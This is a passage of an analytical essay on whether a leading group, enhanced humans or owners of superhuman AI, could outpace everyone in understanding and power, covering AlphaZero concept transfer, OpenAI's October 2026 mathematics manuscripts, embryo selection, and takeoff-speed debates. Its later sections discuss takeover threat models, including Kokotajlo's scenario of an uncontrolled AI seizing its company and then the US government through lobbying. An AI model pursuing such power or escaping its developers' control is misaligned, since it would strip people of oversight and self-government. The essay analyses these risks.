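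McGinn's example was consciousness. He supposed that some property of the brain explains it. Introspection shows us consciousness but not the brain, and observing the brain shows us only cells and chemistry. He argued that we form our concepts from these two sources and extend them by analogy, so we can never reach the concept that would connect consciousness to the brain. But a problem that is merely hard can look like one beyond human understanding for a very long time. Mathematicians tried for more than 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem before Andrew Wiles succeeded.

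The physicist David Deutsch took the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he called humans "universal explainers". Any ordinary computer can run any program that another computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch argued that, likewise, if a human can't understand something that another being understands, the human must be too slow or short of memory, and technology can remedy both. He regarded the idea that some explanations are forever beyond us as no better than belief in the supernatural.

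The weak step in this argument is from computing to understanding. A clerk could carry out every instruction of a chess program by hand and learn nothing about chess. Deutsch could reply that understanding is a computation, so some program must exist that would turn the clerk into somebody who understands. But that program might change the clerk a great deal. Vinge asked in 1993 what fellow feeling a mind that had grown great enough could have with the mind it used to be. If followers can understand the leader only by becoming another kind of being, they have closed the gap in understanding by joining the leader.

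If McGinn is right, only a group whose own minds had changed could permanently leave other people behind in understanding. A company that runs a superhuman AI has human employees, and their minds are closed to the same things as everyone else's. The gap in understanding would lie between the machine and all of humanity, as in Good's argument. The machine's owners might still have far more power than outsiders, because they could use answers that nobody understood.

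### When the subject moves faster than its students

Suppose Deutsch and Sullivan are right and a human could understand anything with enough time. How much this helps depends on how fast the leader is moving. We can measure the leader's new knowledge by the years of study a follower would need to learn it. If the leader produces p years' worth of study every year, and one student gets through one year's worth, then

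yearly growth of the student's backlog = p − 1

After five years with p = 10, the student is behind by 45 years of study, about a working life. The student could learn any single idea in the backlog, but the backlog never shrinks.

Hanson's groups can help for a while. Ten specialists who divide the subject between them can keep up with p = 10. But if p doubles every year, the group needs about 10,000 specialists after ten years, 10 million after twenty, and more people than are alive today after thirty. By then the specialists would also spend most of their effort explaining their parts to each other.

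Better explanations could slow the growth of the gap in understanding. Students now learn in a year the calculus that mathematicians took generations to work out. Followers also don't need to know everything the leader knows, just as a patient can choose between two treatments without a medical degree. But someone has to find those explanations and pick out what matters, and the leader is in the best position to do so. Followers who rely on the leader's teaching haven't closed the gap by their own efforts. Deutsch's remedy of faster thinking and more memory has a similar problem, because followers would need machines comparable to the leader's and a way to get them.

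### Teaching grandmasters with AlphaZero

One experiment has tested whether humans can learn ideas from a machine that outperforms them. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules, and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to identify concepts that AlphaZero used but people didn't know.

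The researchers treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activity, the long list of numbers its network computes for each position. To find concepts, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected, and looked for a direction that consistently separated the two. This produced many candidates, some of them meaningless, so they tested each one by training an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They kept the concept only if the training helped the earlier version choose the stronger version's moves in new positions. Most candidates failed this test. They also dropped concepts that human games could account for about as well as AlphaZero's own games.

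Four grandmasters then worked through positions illustrating the remaining concepts. Each first tried to find the best move unaided, then saw AlphaZero's answers, and finally tried new positions illustrating the same concepts. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often at the end than at the start, though some improved much more than others. They got no verbal explanation and had to infer the concepts from examples.

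This is evidence against the goldfish analogy, since no number of examples would teach a goldfish chess. But the study had only four players and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from chance differences in how hard the positions were. Choosing the right move is also a limited test of understanding, because a player can learn a pattern without knowing why it works.

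Conditions were also very favourable for the humans. The researchers had full access to AlphaZero's network, which a secretive leader would never allow, and they chose concepts that at least another machine could learn. Their students were among the best chess players in the world. AlphaZero did not change during the study, so the students did not have to learn its concepts while it was replacing them with better ones.

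### The mathematics manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. Most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. Many come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that every step follows from the earlier ones.

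Lean makes it possible to check a proof without understanding it. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but the statement may be short even when the proof is enormous. Such a check is a big advantage for followers, because once it succeeds they can use the theorem safely, even if they have no idea why it is true or where else the method would work.

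Less than half of the collection has the advantage of Lean proofs so far. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure as 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts, about 42 percent. By 8 October OpenAI had revised more than a dozen manuscripts and removed three because of a sign error. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that many results have had no independent verification and that the panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

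Within three days, Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) had collected signed responses from mathematicians. The hosts asked for gut feelings, so these are first impressions. Xiaolei Wu read through the group theory results, recognised almost all the major open problems in his field, and had no difficulty understanding what the model claimed to have solved. Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a manifold (a space that looks flat close up) with an object from a distant branch of mathematics, and he recognised two papers that use this trick in the model's solutions to two very different problems. He called the solutions deeply creative, but he could still find his own ideas in them, which a goldfish could not do with a human's work.

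Henry Wilton cares a lot about at least thirteen of the problems on the list. After a cursory look, he reported that the write-ups vary wildly in quality, and he expected to need months to check and digest the proofs. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin.

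It's too early to say whether such papers contain ideas that are hard for humans or are just badly written. The second explanation is worth trying first, because plenty of human mathematicians write badly too. OpenAI had people edit one of the most important papers for readability. That paper claims that the Riemann zeta function, closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros in a region where the Riemann hypothesis implies there are none. Mathematicians could judge the importance of this claim at once. In Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says that a human who did this would instantly get a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics.

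The difference in pace is the stronger reason for worry. The model may produce a result in hours that takes a specialist weeks or months to absorb. If OpenAI published nothing else, mathematicians could divide the 372 families of results among themselves and eventually work through them. If a similar collection arrived every month, they would soon have a backlog that never shrinks. They also can't ask the model to explain its results, because OpenAI hasn't released it. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops on understanding major results, which should help, but it could stop paying at any time.

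Followers also have an unusual advantage in mathematics, because software such as Lean can check the leader's proofs. Nobody has equivalent software for checking a proposed treaty or a plan to reorganise an economy. Followers who couldn't understand the reasoning behind such a proposal would have to judge it by the leader's record or by trying it.

Many mathematicians think the point of mathematics is understanding, not checked answers. More than two dozen Fields medallists had already published an open letter warning that the industry's rush to solve problems threatened its purpose, and Nicholas Williams wrote in response to the October release that the end goal must always be human understanding. Henry Bradford's greatest worry was that bright young people may no longer have a reason to spend the years it takes to become good enough to contribute. If he's right, fewer people will be able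 to follow new proofs as more of them appear.

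## Enhanced humans as the narrow group, from 1997

People who had improved their own brains could leave everyone else behind in understanding as well as in power, unlike the owners of a superhuman AI. Vinge had originally hoped that intelligence amplification would be a safer path to the Singularity than AI, but by the end of his 1993 essay he was no longer sure. One of his informal reviewers had said that amplifying individual humans "creates a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution make us see competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human. He thought much of that deadliness might be unnecessary today, when losers copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises.

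### Silver's two classes

Lee Silver, a molecular biologist at Princeton, described such an elite in *Remaking Eden* (1997). In his scenario for the year 2350, about a tenth of Americans are "GenRich", people who carry synthetic genes their families paid for. They run the economy, the media and the sciences, while the "Naturals" do low-paid work. People still marry across the divide, but GenRich parents press their children not to dilute an expensive inheritance. Silver expected the two classes to eventually become separate species, unable to have children together.

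He thought nobody could stop this. *Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002) summarises his reasoning that parents, who already buy early education to give their children a competitive advantage, will buy early genetic enhancement for the same reason. The British science writer Colin Tudge agreed that the market was powerful but hoped that most people would refuse, out of humility and respect for others. But if most people refused and a few didn't, the enhanced group would be even narrower.

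The split into separate species is the weakest part of the scenario. Choosing among a couple's embryos only picks one combination of genes that the parents already have, so the child could still have children with unenhanced people. To prevent that, engineers would have to make much larger changes, such as adding chromosomes. But Silver's classes could stay apart for centuries without any biological barrier if people married only within their own class.

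### Equal rights between unequal people

Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist, argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights rest on a human nature that everyone shares. He feared that if some people engineered themselves so that they no longer shared it, the basis for treating everyone as equals would be lost.

Annas and colleagues, who are lawyers, thought that "posthumans" would probably regard normal humans as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter, and that normal humans might kill the posthumans first if they could. They therefore called species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction. They proposed a treaty requiring countries to outlaw starting a pregnancy with an embryo that had been cloned or intentionally given inheritable changes. The biophysicist Gregory Stock objected that such a treaty would be unenforceable because every country would have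 an economic incentive to break it and capture the market.

The evidence for the violence is mostly historical. In *The Man on the Moon Immortality and Other Millennial Myths* (2000), Annas pointed to the Crusades, when people killed enemies they had labelled subhuman. In *When Paths Diverge*, Xenopoulos imagines an enhanced ruling class and recalls apartheid from growing up in South Africa. In both cases the two sides had the same biology, and sharing it has never given people much protection. A real difference in ability might make the excuse for domination more convincing, but whether anyone acts on it depends on laws, weapons and which group needs the other.

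The philosopher Allen Buchanan gave the main reply to the worry about equal standing in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He treats personhood as a threshold. Anyone who can give reasons for their actions and respond to other people's reasons is a person, and all persons have the same moral status. Someone far above the threshold may be cleverer or more admirable but doesn't have a higher moral status, just as a brilliant physicist today has no more right to life than her neighbour.

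Not everyone accepts that there is only one threshold of moral status. We think it permissible to do things to mice for people's benefit that we would never do to people, and several philosophers have worried that beings with a higher status than ours might be entitled to treat us similarly. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, argues that Buchanan's response to this worry fails. Nicholas Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, concludes that beings above persons are possible and that we should avoid anything that risks creating them. Whether a second threshold is plausible depends largely on what moral status is based on. If it comes from being accountable for reasons, a second threshold is hard to imagine, because a being either can take part in that practice or can't. But if it comes from how rich a being's interests are, there is no obvious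 reason why ours should be the highest status possible.

Buchanan has the better argument about what the enhanced would be entitled to do, since nobody has described a capacity that surpasses reasoning in the way that reasoning surpasses the ability to feel pain. But his argument wouldn't protect Naturals from rulers who don't know about it or don't care, because moral status doesn't affect the gap in power.

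Buchanan's second reply does bear on power. In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011) he argued that governments would want to spread any enhancement that makes people more productive, as they have spread literacy and vaccination. He also proposed an international institute that could offer prizes for useful innovations, extend the patents of companies that make a product widely available, and license a product to others if its owner kept it scarce. Annas and colleagues had dismissed equal access as "pie in the sky" in a world where, by their count, fewer than ten percent of people could get contemporary medical care. Vaccines support both sides, since they reached most of the world's children, but often decades after they reached rich ones. Buchanan's institute depends on the leaders agreeing to join it. It would work best for enhancements that are more valuable when many people have them, and worst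 for any that states want for their armies.

### What embryo selection could add

The arguments so far assume large differences between the enhanced and everyone else. Embryo selection is the only genetic method now sold as a way to raise intelligence. A couple produces several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and a laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and adds up the tiny estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants to get a "polygenic score". The couple then chooses the embryo with the highest score for implantation.

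Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, concluded that this would probably have significant but not drastic effects over the next 50 years, and that large effects could build up over several generations. The size of the effect depends on how many embryos there are and how good the score is. If parents pick the best of n embryos, a simple model gives

average gain in IQ points = 15 × √(v/2) × m

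Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and v is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. We halve v because genetic variation among siblings is only about half that in the whole population. The last term, m, is how far the best of n random draws usually lies above the average: 1.16 standard deviations for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

| Embryos | Score explains 4% | Score explains 33% | Score explains 50% |
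|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 9.4 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 15.3 | 18.8 |

Better scores help much more than extra embryos do. Going from ten embryos to a hundred raises the gain by only about 60 percent, and few women could produce a hundred.

The first column is close to what was possible in 2019. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Ehud Karavani, Or Zuk and colleagues estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points, or 2.5 centimetres if the parents selected for height. The middle column is close to the maximum that the independent writer Gwern Branwen calculated in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, which was nine points for the best of ten embryos if scores captured everything that the common variants in these studies can explain. The last column assumes a score that predicts half of all variation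 in IQ, and no existing score comes close to that.

The prediction is also unreliable for any one child, which an average gain doesn't show. Karavani and colleagues tested height scores on 28 large families with adult children. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven of the families, and in five that child was shorter than the family average.

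Still, a small rise in a group's average IQ can increase its share of the highest scorers considerably. Suppose a tenth of the population gained 11.5 points and nobody else gained any. If IQ follows a bell curve, that tenth would include about half of the people above 145. With a gain of 2.5 points, it would include 16 percent. So good embryo selection could give a GenRich class a large share of the best scientific jobs without making its members incomprehensible to other people.

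Over several generations, the result depends on whom the enhanced marry. Suppose a family gains s points by selection in every generation. If its members always marry people from families that do the same, the advantage after five generations is up to 5s, which is 12.5 points in the 2019 case and 57.5 in the best case for ten embryos. (The real total would be lower, because selection gradually uses up the variation it works on.) If they always marry outsiders, each child starts with half the parent's advantage and gains s on top:

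new advantage = old advantage/2 + s

This settles at 2s, or 5 and 23 points. The GenRich parents in Silver's scenario are right about dilution, at least arithmetically. Ordinary marriage spreads enhancements beyond the group, and a company's AI doesn't spread that way.

### What companies sell and what geneticists say

Companies have started to sell the service anyway. In October 2024 the Guardian reported that an American start-up, Heliospect Genomics, was charging up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos, and that its managers claimed a gain of more than six IQ points from choosing the best of ten. In the model above, a six-point gain would require a score that explains between 13 and 14 percent of the variation, over three times what the 2019 column assumes. Scores have improved, so this is possible, but a company's claim to customers is weak evidence for it. *Ethical and social implications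 of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* records that by 2026 people could screen embryos for educational attainment, height and skin tone as well as disease. Clinics do not offer this screening as standard care, and professional societies have warned that it isn't ready.

One of their reasons also affects the table. Polygenic scores predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, partly because a score picks up advantages of the family home that siblings share. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, published in September 2026, examined scores for breast cancer risk and found that differences between a couple's embryos were usually modest. It does not recommend polygenic screening on its own as a routine way to choose embryos. Intelligence is a different trait, but choosing embryos for it involves the same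 problem of comparing siblings.

Shai Carmi, who worked on the 2019 estimates with Karavani, says in Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies* that bigger gains, particularly for IQ, might be possible in about 20 years. British law allows embryo screening only to prevent serious diseases, but some other countries have no specific rules, so wealthy couples may be able to go abroad for screening they cannot buy at home.

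Gene editing could in principle do far more than embryo selection. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by advocates of the technology, compares selection to flipping a set of coins several times and keeping the best run, and editing to turning the coins over by hand. The comparison gets the arithmetic right but leaves out some of the biology. Genes can affect one another and usually do several jobs, and scientists often don't know which of two neighbouring variants causes an effect. Nobody has shown that they can safely make hundreds of edits in a human embryo.

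### Sandberg's argument from generations

Sandberg argued in 1998 that gene therapy would spread too fast to create a genetic upper class. His argument works because parents can add to a genetic advantage only once per generation. If the technique reaches everyone else within a few years, only the early users' children born before then will have had a head start.

If a generation lasts 30 years and followers get the technique ten years late, they are a third of a generation behind. At 11.5 points per generation, the average gap is about four points. With the 42-year lag that Comin and Mestieri found for the average technology, the gap would be about 16 points at that rate, and 3.5 points at the 2019 rate of gain. Sandberg was right that a short lag keeps the gap small, and with the methods that exist today, the gap stays small even if the lag is long.

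Sandberg's assumption about rapid spread looks weaker. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, and by 2023 IVF accounted for about 2.6 percent of births in the United States, according to the Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology. Cost is part of the reason, but most couples can also conceive without the weeks of hormone injections and the operation to collect eggs that IVF requires. Mobile phones, his example of fast adoption, are much easier to start using. A technique that works only through IVF could remain a minority practice even in a country where anyone could have it.

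Generations may also become shorter. Biologists have grown working mouse eggs from stem cells. If they could do the same with human cells, a laboratory could make eggs and sperm from selected embryos, combine them into new embryos, and select again, completing several generations in a few years before anyone became pregnant. Shulman and Bostrom thought stem-cell eggs and sperm could greatly amplify the effect of selection. A ten-year lead in that technology might then amount to many generations of gains, and Sandberg's comparison with human reproduction would no longer hold.

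Secrecy would be difficult, though. Enhanced people would leave their DNA on things they touched, such as coffee cups, so others could read which variants they had chosen. Anyone who wanted to copy those variants would still need the laboratory techniques to do so.

### Brain implants

An implant could improve an adult, avoiding the wait for a new generation. In *Leadership in the Era of the Human Singularity*, published in a monograph series connected with the US Army War College, Kunstler (2008) forecast that people with such improvements might be commonplace by 2030. He expected the first to come from military and corporate laboratories, followed by wealthy customers, and then many more people as some enhancements came to cost no more than steroids or cosmetic surgery. The abilities he expected included reading other people's thoughts and controlling machines directly by thought.

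Some patients now have the second ability. Francis Willett and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly had produced 62 words a minute through electrodes in her brain, compared with about 160 in ordinary speech. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, operated on its first patient, a man paralysed below the shoulders, in January 2024. He learned to move a cursor at about 8 bits per second, a measure of how much information his choices conveyed. In January 2026 the company reported 21 participants in its trials. These devices can transform a paralysed person's life, but they are of no use to a healthy person who can work a mouse.

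Vinge wrote in 1993 that a brain-computer connection carrying even 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke victims, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million. But a faster connection may not make anyone much cleverer. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing, talking or playing a video game, although their senses take in vastly more. If that's right, the limit is inside the brain, and a faster connection to a computer wouldn't remove it.

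The closest thing to real enhancement is a memory implant that Robert Hampson and colleagues tested in 2018. They recorded activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms memories, while epilepsy patients did a memory task. They then stimulated the same region with each patient's own pattern for successful recall, and scores rose by about 35 percent relative to the patients' own performance. Epilepsy often damages memory, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a healthy person would gain anything.

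### Childhood as a speed limit

An embryo that parents select in 2026 will be 25 in 2051, about the age at which a talented scientist starts to do original work. Nobody knows how to shorten that time. Eggs made from stem cells could fit ten generations of selection into a few years, but the resulting child would still take just as long to grow up. Once a developer has trained an AI, it can on the same day run as many copies as its chips allow. Even if machine capability doubled only every two years, it would grow almost 6,000-fold over those 25 years.

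Genetic enhancement could produce the leading group only if progress in AI stopped for decades, because of either a technical barrier or a ban that governments enforced. Even then, outsiders would have a generation's warning to pass laws or adopt the technique themselves. Implants might be faster, since adults could receive them, but they would have to progress from restoring lost abilities to creating new ones, and each person would need surgery.

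In 1993 Vinge expected that enhancing human intelligence would be an easier route to superintelligence than building AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. Thirty-three years later, embryo selection promises a few IQ points to children who haven't grown up yet, while an unreleased OpenAI model can produce a mathematical result in about three hours. If a small group pulls ahead in the next few decades, its members will probably be unenhanced people who control very capable AI.

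## How a lead in time becomes a lead in power, 2008 to 2021

People who control very capable AI might be only a few months ahead of their rivals. A lead that short has rarely mattered much in technology, because rivals usually catch up before the leader can do anything drastic with it. Between 2008 and 2021, several writers tried to work out whether AI would be different.

### One project or a whole economy

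*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in late 2008 about how local an intelligence explosion would be. ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly.) One project might improve itself until no one else could catch up, or many projects might trade parts and ideas so that the whole economy grows together. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, and he understood Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10 percent.

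Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It has found a set of tools good for improving each other, and it keeps almost every improvement to itself. Once its costs are low enough, it suddenly takes over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Of the people Hanson knew, Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. His team had an enormous head start in a very important technology, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that it would have made much difference even if the team could have visited the future and seen modern software, because good tools also need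 thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought the comparison failed because Engelbart's tools did not change his team's brains. Writing and science have changed what people know and how they work, but nobody has yet redesigned the brain itself. An AI could rewrite its own code, including the parts that do the rewriting, so each improvement could make it better at finding the next one.

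His best example was human evolution. Only humans built cities, although they separated from chimpanzees just a few million years ago and the two species still share about 95 percent of their genetic material. Somebody watching at the time of the split might have wrongly guessed that chimpanzees would end up 95 percent as good as humans at trading ideas.

Hanson answered that chimpanzees fell behind because they had no way to copy human genes. Among humans, useful innovations have spread by imitation as well as by conquest, which has limited the lead of whichever group had them first. Yudkowsky replied that a human can't install an improved brain algorithm either. Hanson then asked why other AIs couldn't, and complained that he was still waiting for an argument. Yudkowsky was talking about people without AI, who can't use an improvement to an AI's mind, while Hanson was talking about rival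 laboratories with similar AIs, which can use the improvement if they obtain it.

Yudkowsky also used the first nuclear reactor to show how a tiny difference can have huge effects. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago finished a pile of graphite and uranium. Whether its reaction grew depended on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. The reaction would have died away with k at 0.9994, but k was 1.0006, so the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Fermi let it run for 28 minutes, enough for 14 doublings, and the intensity grew about 16,000 times. An identical pile started 28 minutes later would have been about 16,000 times weaker at the end.

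If each improvement to an AI led to slightly more than one further improvement, a short lag could become just as important. But a self-improving AI would have to find a new improvement each time, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, so its growth would be much less regular. The analogy also leaves out copying, since a second team couldn't have brought its pile up to strength by reading about the first team's.

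Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of what decides how far a winner pulls ahead. Hanson listed factors that keep competitors close, such as leaks, shared standards and dependence on other firms' products. Competitors spread further apart when a design's quality depends on a few crucial choices. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added how quickly a competitor can use its own output in its next round of work.

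Hanson's alternative could still leave followers far behind. He expected the world economy to double every week to every month after the next big jump in growth. At that pace, even a one-year lag would be enormous, so followers would stay close only if ideas spread within weeks.

Hanson imagined a future economy in which most workers are emulations (software copies of human brains) and ordinary humans live off their investments. Competition would push the emulations' wages down to subsistence, and owners would shut down those that could no longer pay for their hardware. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, objected that humans could keep their wealth only if millions of emulations obediently accepted their own destruction. Anyone who could make emulations that obedient, he argued, could also use them to take over the world.

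### Bostrom's comparison of takeoff and lag

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the dispute easier to settle in principle by comparing the length of the takeoff, the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, with the second project's lag behind the first. If the takeoff lasts a few days and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader will finish before the rival starts. If it lasts decades, a lag of a few months hardly matters, and several projects will probably go through it together. If the takeoff and the lag are about equally long, either outcome is possible.

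Bostrom looked at races for militarily important technologies to see what lags are normal. Three of these races give a fair idea of the range, measured from the first competitor's successful test or launch to the second's.

| Technology | First country | Second country | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
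| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |

The middle figure depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet device of 1953 got only part of its energy from fusion. The Soviet Union didn't test a design comparable to the American one until November 1955, so by that standard the lag was three years.

A project that finished its takeoff alone might gain a decisive strategic advantage. It could then set up what Bostrom called a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a dictator, an AI, or a democratic world government, so it doesn't have to leave most people without power. But they might depend on the winning project to give them any.

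Thorstad (2024) notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Bostrom thought the takeoff would very likely take between minutes and a few years. In one of Bostrom's models, an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. If a rival follows the same curve but starts 10.4 months later, it will have only doubled when the leader reaches a thousand times its starting level, so the leader will be 500 times as intelligent. Under this model, all three lags in the table would allow a considerable gap, and the longest would allow the leader to finish its takeoff before its rival began.

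Thorstad objects that hardly anything grows so fast for so long. Good ideas usually become harder to find once people have used up the easy ones. By one estimate, computer chip research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up its pace only by devoting far more people and money to it. If AI research went the same way, the leader would reach the hard problems first and slow down while its followers were still solving easier ones. A lag of a few months would then stay fairly small.

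### Christiano's slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, challenged the idea of a sudden takeoff in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already have transformed the economy by then. He thought this weakened the chimpanzee example. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for the ability to do science or make technology, so it could miss a small change that made a huge difference. AI developers care about useful abilities, so they would look for such changes much earlier.

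Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this would be very fast, since world output has recently taken more than twenty years to double. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

If we apply Christiano's definition to two economies, one that is a year ahead is about 1.2 times as capable as the other when output doubles every four years, and twice as capable when output doubles every year. A country with twice its rivals' output is powerful, but it can't easily conquer a coalition of them. On this view, many projects are always close to the frontier, and those behind can join forces against any project that gets too far ahead.

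### Kokotajlo's conversion of months into decades

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, started from Christiano's remark that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Even if that was right, Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that one AI project would become able to take over the world. He was less worried about ambitious people than about an AI that its developers had failed to control. He thought a project with this ability might choose not to rule anybody, and might help the United Nations stop unauthorised AI projects.

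Kokotajlo first tried to estimate how long a lead a country would have needed in the past to take over the world. He borrowed Elo ratings from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to win about 90 percent of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, when navies had begun to build iron-hulled steamships. He concluded that since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world.

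The next step is to convert a lead in calendar time into its equivalent at the old pace of progress:

equivalent lead = calendar lead × how many times faster progress has become

If progress is 10 times as fast as before, a three-year lead is equivalent to 30 years at the old pace, and if it is 100 times as fast, a lead of less than four months is enough to equal those 30 years. Kokotajlo miscalculated when he applied this to a six-month lead, which he said would be like 15 to 150 years. His own range of 10 to 100 times gives 5 to 50 years, and six months reaches 30 years only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

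A project's lead matters only if it lasts long enough to be used. Kokotajlo argued that AI would speed up research much more than it would speed up spies and leakers, who would still be people working in ordinary institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed because skilled workers and entrepreneurs took the designs abroad, but Kokotajlo thought a whole economy was much leakier than an AI project.

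Even if his guess about Germany is right, his historical comparison has a weakness. A Germany sent back from 1939 to 1910 would bring its army, factories and nearly 80 million people. An AI laboratory with an equivalent lead would have mostly software and chips, and need time and other people's factories to turn its designs into weapons.

Christiano objected that a project that refuses to sell its technology earns less than a competitor that sells, so it can buy fewer chips and will eventually fall behind. Kokotajlo replied that companies can survive for years on money from investors or a rich parent company. This is true today, but when the economy doubles every year, money investors set aside at the start soon buys a much smaller share of the world's computers. Governments would have less of a problem, because they could tax the growing economy to pay for a secret project.

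### The mistake in the conversion

A few months after publishing the argument, Kokotajlo realised that he had mixed up two ways of measuring a lead. By January 2021 he had explained the mistake in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is short for decisive strategic advantage). We can count the ideas that the leader has and the follower lacks, or we can ask how long the follower will need to get that many more. The connection between them is

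lead in years = leader's extra ideas / follower's new ideas per year

Suppose the leader has 300 secret ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 ideas a year, which puts the leader three years ahead. The table shows what can happen if progress then becomes ten times faster.

| | Leader's extra ideas | Follower's new ideas per year | Calendar lead | Equivalent at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
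| Before the speed-up | 300 | 100 | 3 years | 3 years |
| After it, with the same secrets | 300 | 1,000 | 0.3 years | 3 years |
| After it, with ten times as many secrets | 3,000 | 1,000 | 3 years | 30 years |

If the speed-up comes from public discoveries that help everyone equally, the leader's calendar lead shrinks to less than four months, which still equals only three years of progress at the old pace. To turn three years into the equivalent of 30, the leader has to collect ten times as many secrets. Kokotajlo had treated the last row as if it followed automatically from the first.

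He explained the difference by comparing two projects to identical cars speeding up on the ramp to a motorway. If the second car enters three seconds after the first, it stays three seconds behind, though the distance between them grows. This is what happens if every project keeps all its ideas secret. If 90 percent of the leading car's acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance between them grows only slightly, and the time between them shrinks dramatically.

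Under superexponential growth, a constant lag does give an ever larger capability ratio, but the same qualification applies. Shared progress tends to shorten the lag. A leader can keep the lag constant only if it makes much of the progress itself and stops others from copying its work.

Kokotajlo didn't give up the conclusion entirely. He guessed that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. He still thought such an advantage was probably more likely than in earlier periods, because leaks would not speed up as much as research. He argued this again in a 2025 exchange with the researcher Tom Davidson. But he admitted that the main argument of his original essay now led to nearly the opposite conclusion. If many groups share in the progress, any one of them is much less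 likely to become dominant.

Kokotajlo found that he and Christiano disagreed less than he had thought. Christiano accepted that a major world power might get far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that gaining such a lead would take less time as progress sped up, but he doubted that a company could do it. Kokotajlo didn't expect a company to fight the United States either. He imagined it using AI to take over the American government through lobbying and activism, probably after the AI had taken over the company. The company would then need an advantage in persuasion but not its own army, because the government already had one.

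### The American nuclear monopoly

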